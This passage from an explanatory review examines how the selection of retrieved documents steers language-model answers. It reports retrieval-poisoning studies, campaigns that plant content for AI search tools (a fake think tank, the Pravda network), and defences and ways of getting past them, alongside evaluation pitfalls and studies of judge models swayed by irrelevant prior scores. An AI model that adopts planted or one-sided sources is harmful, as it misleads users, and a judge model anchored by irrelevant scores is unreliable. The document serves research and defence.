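The answers shifted toward the added passages, and adding more passages shifted them further. Llama 3 8B, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and GPT-4.1 shifted by similar amounts, even though the prompt included an instruction to think critically about what they read.

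A shift in this score shows that an outsider changed the model's answer by choosing what it read, but not whether the new answer is false. A model that becomes less favourable to carbon regulation may have moved towards or away from the best view.

The added passages did at least as well as the ordinary ones in an automated fact-check. The checker compared each sentence with Wikipedia and labelled it as supported, refuted or lacking enough information.

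| | Added passages | Ordinary passages |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences with too little information to check | 68–69% | 71% |
| Supported, out of those it could check | 73–79% | 63% |

This is good evidence that the fact-checker could not detect the attack, but weaker evidence that the passages were true. The checker reached no verdict on more than two thirds of the sentences, and it marked 37% of the checkable sentences in the ordinary passages as refuted, which suggests many of its verdicts were wrong. Wu and Saxena say they told the model that wrote the passages to be factually correct, but their published prompt doesn't mention accuracy. Hu and colleagues checked their posts against source records, so their study is the better test of whether true statements can mislead a model.

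### Material planted for AI search tools

People have already published material in the hope that AI tools will find it. According to The Guardian's *Fake US thinktank set up and funded by Israel sought to game* (2026), a website calling itself the Hanover Institute for Public Policy published 124 reports, totaling more than 560,000 words, in nine days. Novara Media's *Israel Is Trying to Game ChatGPT Results About Gaza and the IDF* (2026) describes the articles as anonymous and framed as questions someone might ask a chatbot.

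The institute had no apparent legal existence and no physical address, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *İsrail finansmanlı, ABD merkezli sahte düşünce kuruluşu, yapay zeka sohbet botlarını etkilemeye*, the Turkish news agency's summary of the Guardian's analysis. The site presented Israel's position on subjects such as the treatment of Palestinian prisoners and hunger in Gaza as neutral research. That makes it a case of one-sided selection with a disguised source, though it doesn't establish how many of the individual statements were false.

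It is also unclear how much effect the reports had. *DOJ filings show Israel's $46.5m Parscale contract included a plan to manipulate* (2026), from the little-known news site YAC News, reports that Perplexity, Copilot and ChatGPT have cited the material. A citation shows that a tool retrieved a page, but not that the page changed its answer.

Other planted material has been plainly false. The Beijing Youth Daily (北京青年报) article *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026) describes marketing firms in China that publish invented reviews and experts for AI tools to find. In one case, an AI platform's list of recommendations included a smart wristband that didn't exist. Lian Yunbo, an AI specialist at a Chinese research institute, compared the practice to giving the model a doctored reading room. A model is more likely to present a claim as a consensus if it appears many times, in a tidy format and from what look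 like many sources.

The best-studied case is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that has published millions of pieces of Russian propaganda. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported in 2025 that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids* (2025) tested four chatbots with 13 prompts and found a rate of 5% (21 of 416 answers). It criticises NewsGuard for using obscure prompts and for counting as repetitions some answers that flagged a claim as disinformation.

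The 34 answers that cited Pravda sites came almost entirely from prompts about narrow claims that reliable outlets had not covered. The researchers call such a gap a data void and consider it a better explanation than successful manipulation. The two explanations are compatible, since someone who wants to influence a chatbot can find a subject nobody else has written about, or invent one. Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, describes an experiment in which researchers posted about a concept they had made up and four AI search tools cited it within a week. The tools did not cite most of the other topics the researchers tried.

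Planted text may also reach a model through training. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that an audit found Pravda content in Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, and signs that language models had taken it in. If a model learned a false claim this way, changing the documents in its context might not remove the error.

### Checking whether any post supports the claim

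Fact-checking would help against an invented wristband but not against the Merabet feed. For cases like that, Hu and colleagues built a program called Grounded Monitor, which checks how each post relates to the claim. A language model labels each post as establishing the claim, suggesting it, counting against it or irrelevant. If g, a and c are the numbers of posts that establish, suggest and count against the claim, and n is the total, the monitor calculates how strongly the feed promotes the claim:

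promotion = (g + a − c) / (n/2, rounded up)

It limits the result to between 0 and 1. If the result is at least 0.5 and g is 0, the monitor warns the reading model that the posts are consistent with the claim but none of them establishes it.

Suppose the claim is that an airport has closed, and there are six posts. Four describe delays, crowds and stranded passengers, one reports that a flight has just landed, and one is about the weather in another city. The promotion score is (0 + 4 − 1) / 3, or 1. No post establishes the closure, so g is 0 and the monitor gives a warning. If the weather post had instead quoted an official closure notice, g would be 1 and the monitor would not give a warning.

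The monitor warned about 91% of the misleading feeds and only 4% of ordinary feeds about the same events. The researchers then tested four models on 158 rumours and 80 true claims, using feeds built by the same procedure. The monitor raised the models' rate of correct decisions by 11.2 to 29.0 percentage points. When the researchers replaced the real names with fictional ones and generated new feeds, the gain was 5.6 to 13.7 points.

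These gains are less impressive than they look. Rejecting a rumour counted as correct, and so did answering "uncertain", which models could choose only when the monitor was in use. A model that accepted no claims would have scored 66%, by being right on all 158 rumours and wrong on all 80 true claims. With the monitor, the four models scored 68 to 77% on the feeds with fictional names, and lower on those with real names. The study didn't test the "uncertain" option without the warning, so some of the improvement may have come from allowing models to withhold judgement.

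The monitor can also cast doubt on true claims. It found a post that directly established the claim in only 39% of the feeds about true claims, so it could have warned about as many as 61% of them. One reason is that it looks for support in single posts. A series of altitude readings can prove that a plane descended rapidly even though no single reading does, but the monitor would treat each reading as only suggestive. Hu and colleagues propose extending it to follow chains of evidence.

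Even a perfect version would check only whether the context supports the claim, so it would not flag the traveller's answer of 23:40.

### Filtering by stance, and what happens when the evidence is lopsided

Wu and Saxena's defence, BiasDef, filters the passages before the model reads them. It assumes that an attacker's passages will be unusually relevant to the question and unusually one-sided. It tries different relevance cut-offs and, for each one, compares the stances of the passages above it with those of the passages below. It chooses the cut-off where the two groups differ most, discards everything above it and gives the model the five most relevant passages that remain.

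The filter reduced the average shift in stance by a factor of 5.1 to 8.6 across the three models on the contested questions, and by factors of 2.5 and 4.9 on two other sets of questions. The filter removed every added passage for more than 70% of the questions. But when the researchers added five or ten passages, about a fifth of the passages that reached the model were still ones they had added.

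An attacker could avoid the filter by writing milder passages, but these would also change the answer less. Wu and Saxena see this as a built-in limit on the attack. The limit may be weaker in practice, because someone who wants to influence opinion may be satisfied with a small shift across many users.

The filter has a more serious problem when the evidence really does favour one side. One of Wu and Saxena's examples is whether the HPV vaccine is safe for adolescents, where large clinical trials and years of monitoring support the answer "yes". Suppose a search returns twenty passages. The eight most relevant are reviews of those trials, and all eight conclude that the vaccine is safe. The other twelve are news stories and opinion pieces with mixed views. The relevant passages are much more one-sided than the rest, which is the pattern the filter is designed to detect. It could discard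 the eight reviews and leave the model with only the news stories and opinion pieces.

Wu and Saxena did not test a case like this, but one of their results suggests something similar. The filter always chooses a cut-off, even if nobody has added anything. With no attack, it reduced the score for retrieving relevant passages from 0.64 to 0.56. They describe such a loss as a drawback of all the defences they tested.

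Their definition of bias doesn't have this problem, because it compares the stance of the passages before and after someone interferes. If the evidence was already lopsided and nobody added anything, the bias is zero. But the filter has only the later passages, so it has to detect interference from the pattern of their stances. The definition has the opposite weakness when the collection was already one-sided for a bad reason. A collection of published antidepressant trials would have a bias of zero by this measure, although journals had left out most of the unfavourable results.

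Forcing a balance between the two sides wouldn't solve this either. Suppose 95 of 100 good studies support a conclusion, and a search program must return five studies with at least two from each side. The opposing studies then make up 5% of the evidence but at least 40% of what the model reads.

A system needs information about where passages came from to distinguish a real consensus from a planted one. Eight reviews by separate teams over ten years deserve more weight than eight articles that one organisation published in a week. The Hanover Institute's 124 reports in nine days would have stood out on that basis, but neither Grounded Monitor nor BiasDef uses the publisher or the date.

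## Evaluations that report repeatability in place of accuracy

Anyone who relies on a search tool or a filter needs to know how often its results are right, and finding out takes reference answers, which are expensive. Running the same input ten times and counting the matches takes none. Some evaluations therefore report repeatability and let readers infer quality from it. The inference has two premises:

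1. This system gives the same result each time.
2. Unreliable systems give varying results.

Therefore, this system is reliable.

The argument is valid if "unreliable" keeps one meaning throughout. If it means "unrepeatable", the second premise is true by definition and the conclusion only restates the first, while if it means "often wrong", the conclusion is informative but the second premise is false. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) gives the counterexample of a model that compares pairs of answers and always picks the first one. Its choices are perfectly repeatable but don't depend on the content of the answers. Two models tested in the paper, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had repeatability scores of at least 0.95. Every pair appeared in both orders, yet the models favoured one position in about 69% and 63% of comparisons, respectively.

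If unreliable systems usually vary their answers, even if not always, then repeatability is some evidence of accuracy. Suppose 95% of accurate systems and 50% of inaccurate ones give the same answer in all ten runs of a test. Passing that test then nearly doubles the odds that a system is accurate. At temperature zero, where most systems repeat themselves, the rates might be 99% and 97%, and passing would barely change the odds.

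Failing a repeatability test is more informative than passing one. If a question has one right answer and a model gives its most common answer in 60% of runs, it can't be right in more than 60% of them. Repeatability also has practical value, because engineers can attribute a changed output to a changed input rather than to chance. But if a repeatable output is wrong, every user gets the same error. *Measuring Stability Beyond Accuracy in Small Open-Source Medical Large Language Models* (2026) warns of this risk in models that persistently recommend inappropriate treatment.

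### Three models and one table of genes

Riasat (2026), in *When Stability Fails*, measured repeatability and correctness on the same task. Riasat gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 a table of gene statistics from lung cancer samples. For each gene, the table listed how much its activity differed between two groups of samples, along with an adjusted p-value. A lower p-value means stronger evidence that the difference is real. Riasat ran each prompt ten times at temperature zero.

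In the borderline task, the models chose 20 genes from 127 whose adjusted p-values lay between 0.05 and 0.15. The reference list held the 20 genes with the lowest values. Riasat compared lists using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of items that two lists share by the number of different items they contain between them:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If one list contains genes P, Q, R and S and another contains R, S, T and U, they share two of six genes, so the index is 0.33. Identical lists score 1, and lists with nothing in common score 0.

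| | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline task: match between runs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Borderline task: match with the reference | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Genes with values up to 0.05: match with the reference | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Match between two wordings of the borderline task | 0.74 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| Invented gene names per run, in a ranking task | 0 | 0 | 20 |

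All three models gave identical results in every run of the borderline task, but GPT-5.2 found only five of the 20 reference genes and Claude found none. Their repeatability scores alone would not have shown this difference in accuracy.

The low scores are weaker evidence about the models than they look. The borderline prompt told the models to use both the size of the difference and the p-value, but Riasat's reference used the p-value alone. A model that followed the prompt could reasonably have chosen other genes, which may explain some of GPT-5.2's low score. The two wordings also differed in meaning, since one asked for a balance of the two measures and the other put the size of the difference first. Gemini's large change may therefore have been the right response, and Claude's unchanged list is suspicious.

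Claude's zeros could come from the model or from a fault in the test. Riasat describes Claude as failing to recover the significant genes, but no gene in the table had an adjusted p-value of 0.05 or less, so the right answer to that prompt was an empty list. Claude may have listed genes that didn't qualify, or the scoring program may have recorded an unreadable reply as a zero. The invented names could come from a model that ignored the table, one that never received it, or one that converted the gene names to another naming system.

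Ten identical runs can't distinguish these explanations, because a faulty test would repeat perfectly too. Asking each model to copy the first row of the table would have shown whether it had received the table. Riasat published the raw outputs, so other researchers can look for a fault. Whether or not they find one, the three models each gave a different answer to the borderline task and repeated it in every run, so at most one of them can have matched any given reference.

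### Ranking models by stability and by correctness

Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, found a likely fault of this kind while auditing one of his own studies. An earlier version had reported that models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Zhipu were inaccessible. One DeepSeek model had failed in all 27 logged attempts. Sarkar then noticed that his program gave up after 60 seconds and logged any slower reply as a connection failure, though models that reason at length can easily take longer. The provider had since retired the DeepSeek model, so he couldn't confirm the cause, and he withdrew the finding.

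In the study, models read prompts written for other AI systems and listed the prompts' parts, such as rules and conditions. Eight models completed enough runs to compare, with two to five runs per prompt. Many of the rules carried explicit markers, so Sarkar could also check the lists from seven of the models against the prompts.

| Model | Match between runs (Jaccard) | Share of marked rules found | Share of claimed copies that were real |
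|---|---|---|---|
| minimax-m2.1 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| gemma3:12b | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| mistral-large-3:675b | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| ministral-3:8b | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| minimax-m2.7 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| qwen3-coder-next | 0.58 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| gpt-oss:120b | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

The models rank differently from column to column. Someone choosing between mistral-large and the much smaller ministral by stability would pick mistral-large, which is less accurate. Only minimax-m2.7 found every marked rule, and it ranked fifth for stability.

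Stability still tracked correctness to some extent, and the least stable model was also the least accurate. Stability had a correlation of 0.76 with the share of rules found and 0.90 with the share of real copies. Without gpt-oss:120b, the correlations fell to 0.28 and 0.77, and neither was statistically significant. But six models are too few to rule out a strong relationship.

The stability ranking was uncertain too, especially at the top, where minimax-m2.1's score came from only three prompts. When Sarkar redrew the set of prompts at random 10,000 times, gpt-oss:120b stayed last in 99% of the usable draws, but each of the top two kept its place in only 68%.

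### What a correlation across ten models can show

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, found the opposite association, in which more consistent models reproduced more clinical mistakes. They measured whether a model agrees with its own earlier work, which is different from repeatability. In one test, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, then answers the new question. They gave ten models twelve such tests. For the medical analysis, they grouped 215 clinician-validated mistakes under 49 medical topics and calculated how often each model reproduced them.

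After the researchers controlled for scores on medical exam questions, the coefficient for consistency was 1.116 on the log-odds scale. A rise of 0.2 in consistency, about one standard deviation, was therefore associated with odds of a mistake about 1.25 times as high, equivalent to an error rate of 45% instead of 40%. The result was statistically significant (p = 0.036) after they allowed for similarities among results from the same model and the same topic.

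The analysis had 440 combinations of model and topic, but the association came almost entirely from differences between models. When Mancoridis and Hitzig compared topics within each model, the coefficient fell to 0.147 (p = 0.66). A model's consistency on seizures, for example, did not help predict whether it would make mistakes about seizures. The effective sample for comparing models was closer to ten than to 440. It may have been nine, because an appendix lists Gemini 3 as removed, and nine models with 49 topics each would give 441 combinations.

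With ten independent data points, a simple correlation must exceed about 0.63 to be significant at the usual 5% level. An observed correlation of 0.65 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from 0.03 to 0.91. The ten models were also not fully independent, since four came from OpenAI and two each from Anthropic and Google.

A model's tendency to approve whatever it reads could also produce both results. Ten of the twelve tests ended in a yes-or-no question where "yes" counted as consistent, so a model with this tendency would score well, and it might miss danger signs in a patient's account. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they have not fully separated consistency from a habit of saying yes. Their result also depended heavily on one test, which asked models to recognise their own incomplete reasoning. Without that test, the coefficient fell to 0.617 and was no longer significant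 by the stricter calculation (p = 0.24).

The analysis covers ten models and the researchers describe it as observational, so it can't establish that making a model more consistent would make it more error-prone.

### Judges that see earlier scores

Many evaluations use a judge model's verdict in place of a reference answer. The judge may also see earlier verdicts, for example when a system revises a text and resubmits it. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In some runs, they added a note that the text was a revision, with an attempt number and an earlier score. They drew that score at random from 0 to just under 4, so it carried no information about the text.

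With the note, seven of the eight judges gave lower scores on average. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average fell by 0.71 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.41. If the passing score was 4, Claude's pass rate fell by 22 percentage points and GPT-4.1's by about 14. The earlier score may not have caused the whole drop, because the note also mentioned a revision and an attempt number. On one text examined more closely, GPT-4.1's score fell by about the same amount whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9.

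That closer look also shows that a repeat test would miss the problem, because the irrelevant information in the note made the first digit of the score more predictable. Without the note, GPT-4.1 gave a 93% probability to a score beginning with 5 and 7% to one beginning with 4. With the note, it gave almost 100% to a score beginning with 4.

The researchers then gave GPT-4.1 real messages that people had already labelled as compliant, drifting from the rules or prohibited. An older classifier had mislabelled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these when it judged them afresh, but only 11.3% when the note included the wrong label. The researchers supplied a wrong label for other messages, and GPT-4.1 switched to it in 10.2% of the cases it had previously got right. When a warning told GPT-4.1 to disregard the note, its accuracy on those other messages did not measurably fall, but the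 warning did not reduce the fall in scores on the one text where the researchers tried it. Leaving irrelevant scores out of the prompt is a simpler remedy.

### Counting judges' votes as independent evidence

Using several judges creates a statistical problem if researchers treat every vote as a separate observation. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had ten judges (five models with two prompts each) compare pairs of answers, so a sample of 100 pairs gives 1,000 votes. One statistical test treated each vote as an independent observation, while the other treated each pair as a single observation.

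On one category of questions, the first test found a significant difference in 79% of samples and the second in 52%. In 28% of samples, only the first test found one. That share was 22% for factual questions and at most 2% for mathematics.

These extra findings may have been true, because the benchmark already labelled one answer in each pair as better, so there was a real difference to detect. But the votes provided less evidence than the first test assumed. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and the first test understated the variance by a factor of about 2.85. If two systems were equally good and the votes were just as correlated, a test designed to give false alarms 5% of the time would give them about 25% of the time.

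Using more accurate judges doesn't remove the dependence between their errors. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 averaged 92% accuracy on 400 pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. By the same formula, the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

### Cohen's kappa measures agreement, not truth

Researchers often defend a judge by reporting Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

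κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the raters agree, and p_e is the share expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each verdict. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

Suppose the railway has changed all its departure times, and two judges have only the old timetable. They check 100 answers, half giving old times and half giving new ones. Each judge intends to pass the old times and fail the new ones, but they make a few slips:

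| | Judge B passes the answer | Judge B fails the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge A passes the answer** | 48 | 2 |
| **Judge A fails the answer** | 2 | 48 |

The judges agree on 96 of the 100 answers. Each passes half of them, so chance alone would give 50% agreement, and kappa is (0.96 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.92. Researchers commonly call that "almost perfect" agreement. Yet all 48 answers that both judges passed are wrong, and all 48 that both failed are right. The judges gave only four correct verdicts, one in each disagreement, and gave those by accident.

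Kappa can also be low when agreement is high. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), two raters agreed on 98 of 100 items, but kappa was 0.00. One rater said yes to every item and the other to 98, so chance alone would have produced the same agreement. Other reliability statistics can mislead in a similar way. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) gives the example of a score of 0.52 that seems to describe the judge but depends mostly on the set of answers. A judge that made no errors would get the same score.

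If one of the raters is a person, kappa measures how well the model matches that person, which indicates accuracy only as far as the person is right. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), the kappa between two independent clinicians was only 0.47, and all four model judges were more lenient than the stricter clinician.

High agreement with trusted people is not enough to justify replacing their scores with an LLM judge's. In simulations for *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) found that for many agreement measures, the risk of a false positive peaks when agreement is "almost perfect". A likely reason is that a small, steady bias towards one system stands out more when the judge makes few other errors. With pass-or-fail verdicts, a higher kappa lowers the risk but doesn't remove it.

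Arawjo recommends having people score a small sample of the answers and using their scores to correct the judge's. In the simplest version, if the judge's average is 4.2 and people score the sampled answers 0.3 lower on average than the judge did, the corrected average is 3.9. Because the correction comes from a small sample, it adds uncertainty, which the reported margin of error should include.

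### Four results to report separately

An evaluation should report repeatability, sensitivity to wording, sensitivity to selection and accuracy as separate results. For the traveller's question, they would look like this:

| Result | What the testers do | The traveller's result | What else to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Run the same input again | 23:40 in ten runs out of ten | Number of runs, temperature, and how the testers counted timeouts and unreadable replies |
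| Sensitivity to wording | Rephrase the question | 23:40 with every wording | Whether the versions really ask for the same thing |
| Sensitivity to selection | Change the documents in the context | Adding the notice changes the answer to 22:55 | Who or what chose the documents, and from what pool |
| Accuracy | Compare the answers with a reference | None of the ten is right | Where the reference came from and how the testers checked it |

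Averaging these into one reliability score would hide the failure that matters to her. If testers have no trusted reference, they should report accuracy as unknown and not substitute repeatability or kappa for it.

Testers should also date the results and keep the raw outputs. The provider retired four of Sarkar's eight models within ten weeks of his measurements, so nobody can repeat the whole study. He could still check the lists for correctness because he had saved 293 of them.

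## How to test whether a stable answer depends on the selection

To learn whether an answer depends on who chose the documents, a tester has to vary the selection as well as the run. There are four practical ways to do this.

### Four tests

**Removing one item at a time** measures how much the answer rests on each document. If A is the answer the model gave with the full context C, then

effect of item i = log P(A | C) − log P(A | C without i)

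A large positive effect means the model is less likely to give the answer without that item. The test can miss redundant evidence. A reader who takes the manufacturer's six positive studies at face value has odds of 729 to 1 that the drug works. Removing any one study still leaves odds of 243 to 1, so no single removal changes her verdict, even though the six studies are her only reason for it. Some evidence supports an answer only in combination. *eTracer* (2026) describes a tool that finds the sentences for and against each part of an answer. When its developers stopped it from reading the context sentences together, its score for finding supporting evidence fell by 18 points, because often several sentences each supplied only part of the support.

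**Redrawing the context** means taking several random selections from the evidence pool and asking the model the same question about each. This shows how much the answer depends on which items were selected.

**Adding the strongest opposing evidence** shows whether the answer can change. Because the tester supplies the evidence, the result doesn't depend on the model's own search, as it does when a prompt tells the model to look for opposing evidence. The traveller's answer changes when someone adds the notice. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. The reader with six positive studies would need ten negative ones before her probability fell below 50%, so she would be right to keep her verdict after one or two.

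**Asking before the evidence is shown** helps separate answers the model gives from memory from those it takes from the evidence. The tester should then ask again with the evidence in a new conversation, so that the first answer isn't part of the context. If the model can't give a departure time without the timetable and gives 23:40 with it, whoever chose the timetable determined the answer. If it gives 23:40 both times, the source is less clear, because the second answer may still come from the timetable. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) found that when a model could answer from memory and the passage also contained the answer, the model relied on the passage 87% of the time.

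### Redrawing twenty drug studies

Of the twenty drug studies, six were positive and fourteen negative. Suppose a lottery, rather than the manufacturer, picks six of the twenty, which it can do in 38,760 ways. A perfect reasoner that ignores how the studies were chosen reads those six. It starts at even odds that the drug works, then triples the odds for each positive study and halves them for each negative one. It answers "it works" if the probability ends above 50%, which takes at least three positive studies.

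| Positive studies among the six | Number of selections | Share of selections | Probability that the drug works | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,003 | 7.7% | 1.5% | It does not |
| 1 | 12,012 | 31.0% | 8.6% | It does not |
| 2 | 15,015 | 38.7% | 36% | It does not |
| 3 | 7,280 | 18.8% | 77% | It works |
| 4 | 1,365 | 3.5% | 95% | It works |
| 5 | 84 | 0.2% | 99.2% | It works |
| 6 | 1 | 0.003% | 99.9% | It works |

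Of the selections, 22.5% lead to "it works" and 77.5% to "it does not". The reasoner has no randomness, so it always gives the same answer for the same six studies.

| | How often two answers agree |
|---|---|
| Same selection, run twice | 100% |
| Two selections drawn at random | 65% |

The second figure is 0.225² + 0.775². The manufacturer's package is the only selection in the last row of the longer table, and a repeat test would not distinguish it from the other 38,759 selections.

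The reasoner is right to ignore the selection rule here because the studies were chosen at random, and its answers differ only because six studies are a small sample. When agreement between selections is low, the answer from any one selection is unreliable, however often the model repeats it.

The result depends on both the number of draws and their size. Five redraws would all give the same answer 28% of the time, while twenty would do so less than 1% of the time. If each draw contained sixteen studies, the answer would always be "it does not", because even a draw with all six positives would include ten negatives. Part of that stability is an artefact of overlap, since any two such draws share at least twelve studies. A tester should report the size of the pool and of each draw. With a real model, the tester should also run each selection several times, so that ordinary variation between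 runs isn't mistaken for an effect of selection.

### When someone has already filtered the pool

Redrawing can't show the effect of evidence that the pool lacks. If the tester has only the manufacturer's six positive results, any three of them give odds of 27 to 1, so every draw gives the same answer, "it works."

The same thing happens with the real antidepressant trials that Turner and colleagues counted. Only three of the 51 published trials looked negative. Suppose the reasoner treats them all as studies of one drug, with the same likelihoods as before. Any six published trials must include at least three that look positive, so it always answers "it works", and a tester with only the journals would find the answer perfectly stable. If the six came from the regulator's files, where 38 of 74 trials were positive, it would answer "it does not" for about 31% of selections. The likelihoods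 are invented, so these verdicts don't apply to the real drugs.

Finding out what evidence is missing requires information from outside the selected pool. Comparing the conclusion with a known reference answer can show that it is wrong, but not which evidence would have corrected it. An outside search can find the missing documents if it covers sources the original selector didn't control, rather than the same journals again.

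The most direct remedy is a register of all the studies. In medicine, researchers enter a trial in a public register, with its planned size and main outcome, before the first patient enrols. Nobody knows the result at that point, so it can't influence whether the trial is listed. Many leading medical journals have required registration for publication since 2005.

A reader who receives six positive studies and finds twenty on the register knows that fourteen are missing. She can ask for them, or draw her own conclusions if the manufacturer refuses. The register also lists each trial's planned outcome, so she can check whether the published paper reports it. But a register may not contain the results, and it misses unregistered trials.

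Few of the files people give to language models have an equivalent. A research agent could at least list every document its searches return before judging any of them. The list would supply the missing total for documents the agent found and discarded, but not for those it never found.

### Fingerprint examiners and the order of evidence

Forensic scientists have tested a related safeguard, partly because several experts once agreed on a fingerprint match that was wrong. In 2004, three examiners at the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) matched a print on a bag of detonators from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. A fourth examiner, whom Mayfield had hired, agreed. Mayfield spent two weeks in custody before investigators found a man whose print matched better.

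The American Association for the Advancement of Science describes the Mayfield error in its review of fingerprint science (AAAS, 2017). An official inquiry found that the examiners noticed about ten points of similarity, then began to "find" others in the crime-scene print that only Mayfield's print suggested.

Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, tested five fingerprint examiners with an average of 17 years' experience. Each had agreed months earlier to be tested at an unannounced time. A colleague then gave each examiner a pair of prints and said it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched. Each pair was actually one the same examiner had declared a match about five years before. The examiners were told to ignore the background and judge only the prints. Three now said the prints definitely did not match,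 one said there was too little information to decide, and one repeated the original verdict.

The design is strong because it uses the same people and the same prints, but five people is a very small sample and the false story was extreme. The examiners also judged no pairs without a story, so we can't tell how often they would have changed their minds without one.

Dror and Charlton made that comparison in a second experiment, *Why Experts Make Errors* (2006). They gave six examiners eight pairs each from the examiners' own past cases. Half the pairs came with ordinary case information, such as that the suspect had confessed. The examiners changed 4 of 24 decisions when they had this information and 2 of 24 when they didn't. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* cites a rate of 17% for such changes, which matches the 4 of 24. The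 8% rate without the information is just as important, and a difference of two decisions could easily be chance.

A larger study found experts fairly resistant to context. In *Testing for Potential Contextual Bias Effects During the Verification Stage* (Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim, 2009), 43 specialists and 86 medical students judged six pairs of prints, some after seeing another examiner's conclusions. Among those who saw the conclusions, the specialists made 4 errors and the students made 46. The context still made the specialists more reluctant to declare a match. These experiments show that background information can change an expert's reading of a print, but not how often it does so in casework.

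The safeguard is linear sequential unmasking, which Dror, Thompson and colleagues (2015) set out in *Context Management Toolbox*. The examiner analyses the crime-scene print and records its features, and how certain each one is, before seeing the suspect's print. The examiner can change this record later, but only within limits. A laboratory might let examiners add features but not delete them, or might ask for a blind review by a second examiner before anyone revises a feature marked as certain.

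A later version applies the same idea to all kinds of evidence. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* says that, in this version, the least biasing, most objective and most relevant information should come first. Laboratories can also divide the work between a case manager, who talks to the police, and an analyst, who receives only the information needed for the comparison.

Warning examiners about bias isn't enough, according to AAAS. To correct for a piece of information, people would need to know that it had influenced them, in which direction and by how much, and introspection doesn't reveal this.

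Some forensic scientists reply that context makes their decisions more accurate, since a confession, for example, is evidence. Dror (2025), in *Biased and Biasing*, points out that a court may then count the confession twice. Suppose a confession multiplies the odds of guilt by 4 and a matching print multiplies them by 10, for a total of 40. If the examiner has already let the confession strengthen the report on the print, the court may multiply by 4 again and reach 160. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes another response to this argument, a statistical model by William Thompson in which irrelevant information that lowers an examiner's threshold for declaring a match can markedly raise the risk of convicting an innocent person.

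### What transfers to language models

Models are easier to blind than people. A new conversation contains nothing from the old one, so a tester can give a model the same documents with and without the user's theory on the same afternoon, whereas Dror and colleagues compared judgements made five years apart. Developers can also copy the case manager's role by giving the user's theory to one model call and only the documents to another, which records its findings before anyone compares them with the theory.

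The theory has to be absent from the conversation, though, because it may still influence a model that has been told to set it aside. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on scenarios that mentioned a person's race and gender. In one condition, the conversation also contained a version without those details, and the models had to judge only that version. Race and gender no longer significantly predicted their answers, but the answers still differed from those of models that had never seen the details.

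The forensic procedure is also limited because it controls the order in which someone sees the evidence but assumes that the laboratory already has it. The examiners in the Mayfield case had both prints, but the traveller's model could follow the procedure perfectly and still lack the notice. No one can blind a model to what it learned in training, either.

### Tracing an answer to parts of its context

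Removing documents one at a time is slow because a file with 1,000 passages needs 1,001 runs, even if the model always gives the same answer to the same input. Context attribution methods score each part of the context by its contribution to the answer, and most recent work on them aims to compute the scores with less computation or make them more informative.

ContextCite, a method from 2024, deletes random groups of passages, measures how probable the original answer remains each time, and fits a simple formula to the results. *Tokengeist* (2026) describes how it works. With v_i equal to 1 when passage i is present and 0 when it isn't, the formula is

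log-odds of the answer ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_n v_n

The weight w_i is the passage's score. A high score means that the answer becomes less probable without the passage, but does not by itself show that the model attended to it.

Two other methods date from late 2026. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) works out how few calls to the model are enough to approximate every one-at-a-time effect. In *DeltaTrace*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measure how much the probability of a fixed answer changes when they mask the context, then divide that change among the words. A word's score is positive if it supports the answer and negative if it opposes it, and the scores can be summed over a sentence or passage.

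An agent's answer may rest on a summary that the model wrote several steps earlier, so tracing the answer to its sources takes more steps. *Tokengeist* traces each step back to the one before. For one small model, this raised the share of true sources found from 42% to 86%.

*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) explains that researchers check such scores by deleting the highest-ranked passages and seeing whether the answer's probability falls as much as it should. This tests whether the scores describe the model accurately. Perfect scores are easy to calculate for the reasoner in the drug example, because each positive study adds 1.10 to the log-odds and each negative one subtracts 0.69. The six studies in the manufacturer's package therefore each score 1.10. These scores are exactly right, but they don't reveal the fourteen missing studies, because a method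 can score only what is in the context.

### Judging whether the context is enough

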